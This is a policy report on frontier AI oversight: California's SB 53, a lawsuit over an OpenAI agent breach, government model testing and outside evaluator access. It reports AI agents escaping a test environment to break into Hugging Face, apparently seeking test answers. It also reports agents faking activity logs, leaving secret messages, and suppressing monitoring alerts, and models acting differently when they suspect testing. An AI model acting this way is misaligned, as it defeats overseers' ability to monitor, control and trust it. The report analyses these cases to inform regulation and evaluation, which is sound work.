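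The public doesn't see everything that companies must report. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

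An initial incident report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only those reports that come from developers.

| Subject | Public version | Confidential version |
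|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, with any redactions described | The developer keeps the unredacted text for five years |
| Release of a new model | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | The developer keeps any redacted passages for five years |
| Risk from internal use | The general approach, as part of the framework | Summaries of assessments go to the emergency office |
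| Critical safety incident | No individual report; anonymised yearly totals go to the legislature and governor | Report to the emergency office within 15 days |
| Employee's warning to the attorney general | No individual report; anonymised yearly totals go to the legislature and governor | The warning itself |

Californians can't obtain the confidential reports through a public records request. The emergency office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office may struggle to write an informative summary without revealing which company it means, because there are so few frontier developers.

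A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the statute's fines don't apply to them.

The law has made companies' voluntary promises binding, but the companies still write them, which gives them a reason to be vague. A company that promises to stop 95% of attacks can be fined if it stops only 90%, whereas one that promises "appropriate" safeguards runs much less risk of a fine. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework.

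Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They say SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because companies have most of the expertise, and gives government the power to check the companies' claims. They argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, and that the disclosures should give them evidence for better ones. They also call for California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California emergency office.

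ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this criticism, since it provides for reports to the emergency office but doesn't set up inspections or require the office to examine the unredacted documents. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

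### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Just over six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside world, then moved through OpenAI's research network to the internet. They apparently targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

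An official from the emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, explaining that the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The statute supports part of that explanation. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

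- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but published accounts of the breach describe no deaths or injuries. The breach probably wasn't a catastrophe under the statute either. A catastrophic risk can involve an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the statute also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing public suggests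 that the breach did harm on that scale.

The deception category is harder to rule out because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. According to Mission Local's account of the investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the developer's monitoring.

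Goyal and colleagues, like KQED, describe the exemption for evaluations too broadly. The statute exempts deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", such as a test in which a developer deliberately tempts a model to mislead its overseers. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and nobody had asked the models to leave the test environment or falsify records.

OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the safeguards removed does invite a model to get around controls, and that breaking into one company doesn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of a billion-dollar disaster. But OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The statute doesn't define how large an increase in risk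 is "material".

The official also spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs. A company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so new evidence of deception could arguably have created a duty to report even if the original breach had not. Goyal and colleagues are right that the state didn't treat the breach as reportable, but the law's text leaves more room for disagreement than they suggest.

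The narrow wording was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting every near miss and the state from reading those reports, but the state may learn nothing from a serious failure that happens to hurt nobody. A warning would be most useful at that point, which is why air safety investigators study near misses.

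The state might not have learned much from a report on this breach. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, within days of hearing about it from Hugging Face, so the 15-day deadline would probably have fallen after the announcement. A broader reporting duty would have mattered more for incidents that nobody outside the company knew about. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

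California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches when hackers attack them, but, as KQED pointed out, no similar law requires an AI developer to tell the public when its own model did the hacking.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover behaviour like the Hugging Face attack whether or not anyone was injured. The quoted proposal is about monitoring, so the state would learn the results only if the law also required developers to report them.

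### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing powerful models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

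Bonta brought the case under two general laws, neither of which requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

His choice of laws doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have reported the breach under SB 53. He may have thought a reporting claim too weak, or he may have wanted more than a fine for failing to report. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. That is much less per violation than SB 53's maximum, but the total would depend on how many violations he could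 prove.

The case also shows that a state may still know little after it starts asking. OpenAI has told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions during testing when agents escaped its control, according to the complaint. Bonta's office says the company hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The office also complains that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

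A group of state attorneys general had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the 80 cases are the company's own count of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks.

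The state has also drawn some of its evidence from what OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a later research paper which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Developers who see their own publications quoted in a lawsuit may decide to publish less. Kolt and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested protecting developers from liability arising from their safety reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not protect companies from that liability.

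There is a good argument for leaving it that way. A company that could avoid liability by reporting an incident would have less reason to prevent one. A narrower protection might work better. It would bar the state from using the report as evidence, but the state could still sue over the underlying conduct if it proved the facts another way.

October's finding could also count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 if the agents used deception and the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents were working inside the company, so the exemption for evaluations might not apply. If OpenAI reported the finding to the emergency office, that report is confidential.

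### Protection for whistleblowers

Because the state doesn't inspect developers, it depends heavily on employees to report when a company's public account is wrong. SB 53 therefore added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's labour law. A frontier developer can't use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations, or retaliate against one who does.

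SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects a covered employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's disclosure rules. She can report her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The chapter doesn't protect her if she reports to a newspaper or to the state's emergency office, which receives the developer's own incident reports.

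Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update each employee who files one every month on what they are doing about it. Directors and officers see these reports at least quarterly, except any director or officer the employee has accused.

If a company punishes an employee and she sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her anyway. A court can order temporary protection during the case and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

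The main weakness is that "covered employee" includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose someone on the invented biology team objects to the company's public statement that it has "addressed" the jailbreak, because she knows it still works one time in ten. She is probably covered. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report the statement to the attorney general, although the company might reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

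An engineer in another department who hears the same thing probably isn't covered. She could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The outside evaluator who worked on the model isn't the developer's employee, so the new chapter doesn't override the confidentiality terms in the evaluator's contract.

If OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, an employee who reported the company's silence wouldn't have been reporting a violation of the incident rules. She would have needed to reasonably believe that the escaped agents posed a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had misled the public about such a risk. An employee without a lawyer might well decide not to report.

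### Outside auditors and the laws elsewhere

Several newer laws rely less on what companies say about themselves. SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

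In September 2026 Newsom also signed two bills that create a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a critical newsletter article. OpenAI had dropped its opposition to both. The article argues that the biggest companies have shaped the proposed safety rules to suit themselves, because they can afford auditors and compliance departments more easily than smaller competitors can. It also complains that the remedies discussed after the breach didn't address its engineering causes, such as the faulty isolation of the test environment. That second criticism depends on what auditors may inspect. They would miss a badly isolated test system if they read only policies, but might find the flaw before a model does if they can examine the system itself.

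The European Union gives a regulator a more direct role. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", and a company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California's statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise on each, and the company publishes its framework rather than submitting it to an official for assessment. A regulator has the expertise to notice a weak promise and can ask about it in private. Publication lets journalists, rivals and researchers look for weaknesses too. The Code also has rules on the access developers should give outside evaluators.

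The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal proposals would require audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill and would bind developers only if it became law.

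## What governments test and what they publish

California's officials learn about AI models mostly from what developers write. The American and British governments also test models themselves, through CAISI and UK AISI, so they can find problems that a developer missed or left out. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Both have published some results, but in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing. The American government has since created a second testing programme around the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic spying service, under rules it won't publish. UK AISI still publishes, but it depends on American companies for the most advanced models, and in September the White House asked two of them to hold back their newest models.

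### How a government test works

A test usually begins with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs during the Biden administration with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. After the change, its tasks included making agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

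The developer then supplies a model, before or after its release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That total doesn't show how many models CAISI tested or how much work went into each evaluation.

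Testers can ask a wider range of questions in a classified setting. A weapons specialist could question a model about facts the government keeps secret and judge whether its answers are right. CAISI can draw on such specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. However, the testers may not be allowed to tell the developer exactly what its model got right.

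Suppose the developer in the invented biology test has an agreement of this kind. Three weeks before release, it gives a government institute the release version and the helpful-only version. The institute's staff put their own questions to the helpful-only version and spend several days attacking the filter on the release version. They find the splitting trick, which the developer already knew about, and a second trick that it didn't. They report both to the developer, which adjusts the filter.

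The institute now has to check the repair, and a few attempts won't be enough. If the second trick still works one time in ten, a tester who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing it fail every time. She needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. She also needs to test the version that customers will get, which the developer may still be changing the day before release.

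Finally, the institute decides what to tell the public. It could publish a report, leave the developer to describe the test in its system card, or say nothing. Confidentiality promises and classified material limit its options.

### Flaws that government testers found

Private testing has led at least one company to change its products. OpenAI said it fixed the two flaws CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. It also made a fix after UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5. UK AISI couldn't verify that fix, but OpenAI said its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking, according to Transformer.

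There is stronger evidence that the flaws existed than that they were fixed. OpenAI had little reason to invent weaknesses in its own products, but it had an obvious interest in reporting that it had fixed them. In the GPT-5.5 case, the people who confirmed the fix were working for OpenAI.

UK AISI seems to have found more vulnerabilities than CAISI, at least among those made public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In those cards, the companies credited UK AISI with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies couldn't describe because the tests were classified, so the count isn't a fair measure of its skill, though it is one of the few measures available to outsiders.

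Funding could also explain the difference. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. By either figure, the US spends far less than the UK on testing models, even though most of the leading developers are based in the US.

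### How CAISI stopped publishing

The American government had already shelved one red-teaming report before CAISI got its name. The report covered a two-day exercise in October 2024, when researchers attacked AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The products included Meta's Llama model and a system for making AI avatars. The teams found 139 new ways to make the products go wrong, for example by giving false information or leaking private data. They also found weaknesses in a NIST guide meant to help companies assess their own systems.

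NIST finished the report near the end of President Biden's term and never published it. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) attributes this to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies. The product makers had people at the exercise, so they could learn about their products' flaws. Other companies that used the NIST guide had no report showing where the guide was weak.

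CAISI published assessments of AI models under President Trump, but its position became unstable in the spring of 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the announcement of the three new testing agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department didn't immediately explain why.

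In June, unnamed people told the *Wall Street Journal* that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI (the article appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside the government.

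The White House didn't publicly justify the halt. When asked about it, a spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The article connects the halt to growing national security concerns, especially after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. It also describes a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence over it, and some were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, lobbied to preserve the centre's power.

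CAISI made at least one exception to the halt. On 23 July, it published a joint report with the British institute on a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It is hard to argue that scores for hacking ability are too dangerous to publish when the government has just published them for a foreign competitor's model. A report on an unreleased American model could still alert attackers to abilities they can't yet test for themselves, which would justify delaying publication until the model's release but not banning it permanently.

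Politicians from both parties objected. In a letter his office released on 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, arguing that its research helps American companies build better models and tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department for its specific reasons for blocking the reports. He was also concerned that CAISI was withholding findings about how Chinese AI systems manipulate content.

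In November CAISI still wasn't publishing its research, the Associated Press reported. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent director, because Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had left after a few months. According to two unnamed former officials, the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

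### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, created a separate process for testing how well models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it is meant to work. National security officials design a classified set of tests and set a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and if its developer has chosen to take part, the government asks for access for up to 30 days. The model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, only after that. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

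Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official said the detailed framework was finished by its deadline. Officials then told a handful of technology companies that they wouldn't publish it, although they planned a public event to promote it, according to the news site Semafor. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the tests to volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

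The White House didn't answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping details of the test secret. One plausible reason is that a developer who knew the questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below the threshold. That would justify hiding both, but not the timetable or how officials choose trusted partners, because knowing those wouldn't help a developer cheat.

The programme is voluntary, but the government can also restrict models without a company's consent, which makes Thierer's complaint about licensing easier to understand. Earlier in 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that has seen this may agree to a test it would rather avoid, and if refusing is risky, companies have a stronger claim to know the rules.

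The public also doesn't know which companies have volunteered. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Customers therefore may have no way of knowing whether the government tested a new model.

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation's analysis, objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and makes the final decision about which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, nobody outside the process has enough access to notice. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. Liu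 also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

Her proposal would add a second opinion without revealing secrets. It would do less to make the process independent of the government, because these centres already work for the security agencies whose judgement they would check. A centre that depends on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is bad.

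The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework. In September the government gave it 132 pages of records, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, argues that restricting the criteria to a few powerful officials and companies invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. The group expected to agree with the government on a timetable for releasing more records.

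President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal AI policy. That month it told developers to report security incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. California already requires such reports by law, but only for a narrow range of incidents. It isn't clear how the Force would punish a developer that didn't report an incident, or how much of what it learns will become public.

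### UK AISI's reports and its access to American models

UK AISI publishes results for named models. Its work on GPT-5.5 is a good example of how much a government can disclose without helping attackers. The institute reported that the model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model at the time on individual hacking tasks. It also disclosed that the model had been jailbroken and that the institute could not verify the fix. An attacker who reads this would still have to find a jailbreak that works on the released version.

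For their joint report on Kimi K3, the institutes used ExploitBench, a test that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a complete working attack. They compared Kimi K3 with other models and included 95% confidence intervals. UK AISI also publishes advice for other testers. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes guidance from October on problems that arise while developers train and evaluate models.

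The institute can test a model before release only if the developer cooperates. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic hadn't provided Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. De Zoete pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

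Later that month, *Politico* reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly notes that the two companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Business Standard).

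An unnamed American official gave *Politico* two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with its partners. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them. The second was that the developers "are American companies" and that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. If the government did follow it every time, the British test of GPT-6 Astra must have come after an American one. The policy would then delay UK AISI's access rather than deny it, although a delay matters a great deal when developers launch models within days of finishing them.

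On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to its questions, so the *Telegraph* is the only source for the reversal. Even if the report is right, the episode showed that an informal White House request can interrupt British testing without any change in the law or the institute's agreements.

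Much less is public about other governments. If Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, no other government had it. The earlier export controls went further and barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The EU's AI Office receives safety frameworks from companies that sign its code, but a framework doesn't let it test their models. Countries without access still face the risks. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

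### Whether outsiders can trust a confidential test

Confidentiality makes some tests possible. A developer is more likely to give testers an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if it trusts them to keep quiet, and weapons specialists can't use classified knowledge in a test whose details will be public.

As a result, outsiders can't tell a thorough test from a careless one. In the invented example, the institute could announce that it had found no remaining problem after either five failed attempts or 500, but only 500 would be good evidence. Testers can also look for the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers would miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way unless they examined every step.

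Outsiders also can't tell whether officials paid attention to the results. CAISI seems to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models a few days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the test apparently had little influence on the decision. The main influences were presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Secrecy can hide either a warning that officials ignored or a restriction that the tests gave no reason for. Developers and the public both have an interest in knowing which has happened.

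Governments crash-test new cars and publish the results, which helps buyers choose and gives manufacturers a reason to improve. AI test results are riskier to publish than crash data because they can include jailbreaks that others could use, but a tester could publish a safety rating and withhold the jailbreaks.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An NSA test of hacking ability wouldn't show whether a model leaks its users' medical details, and there is no good security reason to keep a test for such leaks secret.

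Private auditors may fill some of the gap. Under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact from September, leading developers promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But a company can limit what its auditors see, and it has no such control over what a government already knows from classified work.

A reasonable minimum would be for the government to publish which model version it tested, how long the testers had, how many attempts they made, whether they retested the fixes and whether any serious concern remained at release. It could do this without revealing any test questions or jailbreaks. For classified tests, it could publish the same facts in broader terms and let a second team with security clearance examine the rest.

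OpenAI kept cooperating with UK AISI after the institute published its findings on GPT-5.5. It credited the institute with finding flaws in GPT-5.6 and let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. This suggests that developers would not stop cooperating if testers published embarrassing results, as officials might fear, though one company's conduct over a few months can't show how every developer would react. The White House, not a developer offended by a published report, interrupted British testing in September.

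## How much access outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators need more than access to a model before its release. Their findings also depend on how deeply they can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. Evaluators usually ask for more of all three, while developers worry about leaks and theft. Recent experiments suggest that deeper access helps a great deal with some questions and hardly at all with others.

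### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator can learn a lot from outputs alone. In the invented biology test, she could ask the helpful-only model her own questions and try to get past the release version's filter. If she can also read the model's raw reasoning, she has a better chance of telling whether a model can't answer or won't.

An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so her results depend heavily on which ones she chooses. Black-box testing is also unreliable at finding backdoors, according to Charnock and colleagues. Backdoors are behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, so an evaluator who never types the trigger won't see them.

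Grey-box access makes some measurements much more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice virology question 30% of the time. If an evaluator estimates that rate from 100 attempts, her margin of error is about 9 percentage points. If she can see the probability the model gives each option, she can read off the 30% in one attempt, at least when the model answers without reasoning first. If she is allowed to train the model further on her own examples, she may bring out abilities that prompts alone don't.

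An outside evaluator with white-box access can look inside the model for signs that it is lying. She can also search for jailbreaks systematically using gradients, which show how small changes to the input or weights would alter the output.

Brundage and colleagues call access to source code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. An evaluator could receive it at any of these depths. Training data helps her interpret a score. If the developer removed virology papers before training, a low score may mean the model lacks the knowledge, whereas a model that has only learned to refuse still has it. She can also learn from internal reports that a reassuring result came from a weak test, or that the developer published only the scores it got with safeguards on.

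Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. In one to three weeks, they can usually run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Over a longer period, though, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators' version is no longer the one customers get.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which strengthens the case for white-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI measured how often OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers deleted the parts of o3's written reasoning that suggested it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted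 such reasoning. An ordinary test of o3 could therefore miss almost half of its covert actions. An evaluator with standard black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough either. Anthropic's Mythos Preview rarely wrote that it might be in a test (0.8%), but examining its activations revealed signs of unwritten suspicion more often (6.5%). A separate Anthropic analysis with another tool gave 16%, so the estimate may depend a good deal on the method.

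Anthropic has also suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion in its own tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same whenever a developer's staff can. Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from deeper access, but this request is hard to dismiss, because a developer that uses a technique in its own tests evidently thinks it is worth using.

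### Three access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It refers to three standards: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each standard, and each level includes everything the previous ones allow.

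| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Black-box, including raw reasoning, helpful-only versions and the option to switch filters off | Grey-box: adds answer probabilities, the filters' responses and further training on the evaluator's data | White-box: adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
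| Information | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; how well the safeguards perform; brief assurances about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and the settings of the finished product | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
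| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluator's results |

The 20-day figure comes from the Code, which treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. The rest of the table is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the Code, and they accept that others may read it differently. Meeting one of the three standards doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Code.

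Defining best practice by what companies already do is somewhat circular. Charnock and colleagues based their access levels partly on companies' public reports, so a habit of granting little access could lower the standard companies have to meet. Apollo wants a higher standard for tests of deception and loss of control. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to be able to see the model's activations and raw reasoning, train the model further, and test versions with fewer safeguards. That would move part of Level 3 into the ordinary standard.

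### What developers have granted

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers against the Code's rules on outside evaluation. Much of its information came from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest testing period reported | Whether the developer keeps evaluators' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version of the model | Not given | No |
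| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Deletes on request, where feasible |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Release candidate or preview, with filters off | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | No |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than 5 weeks | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not given | No |
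| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No information | No information | No information |

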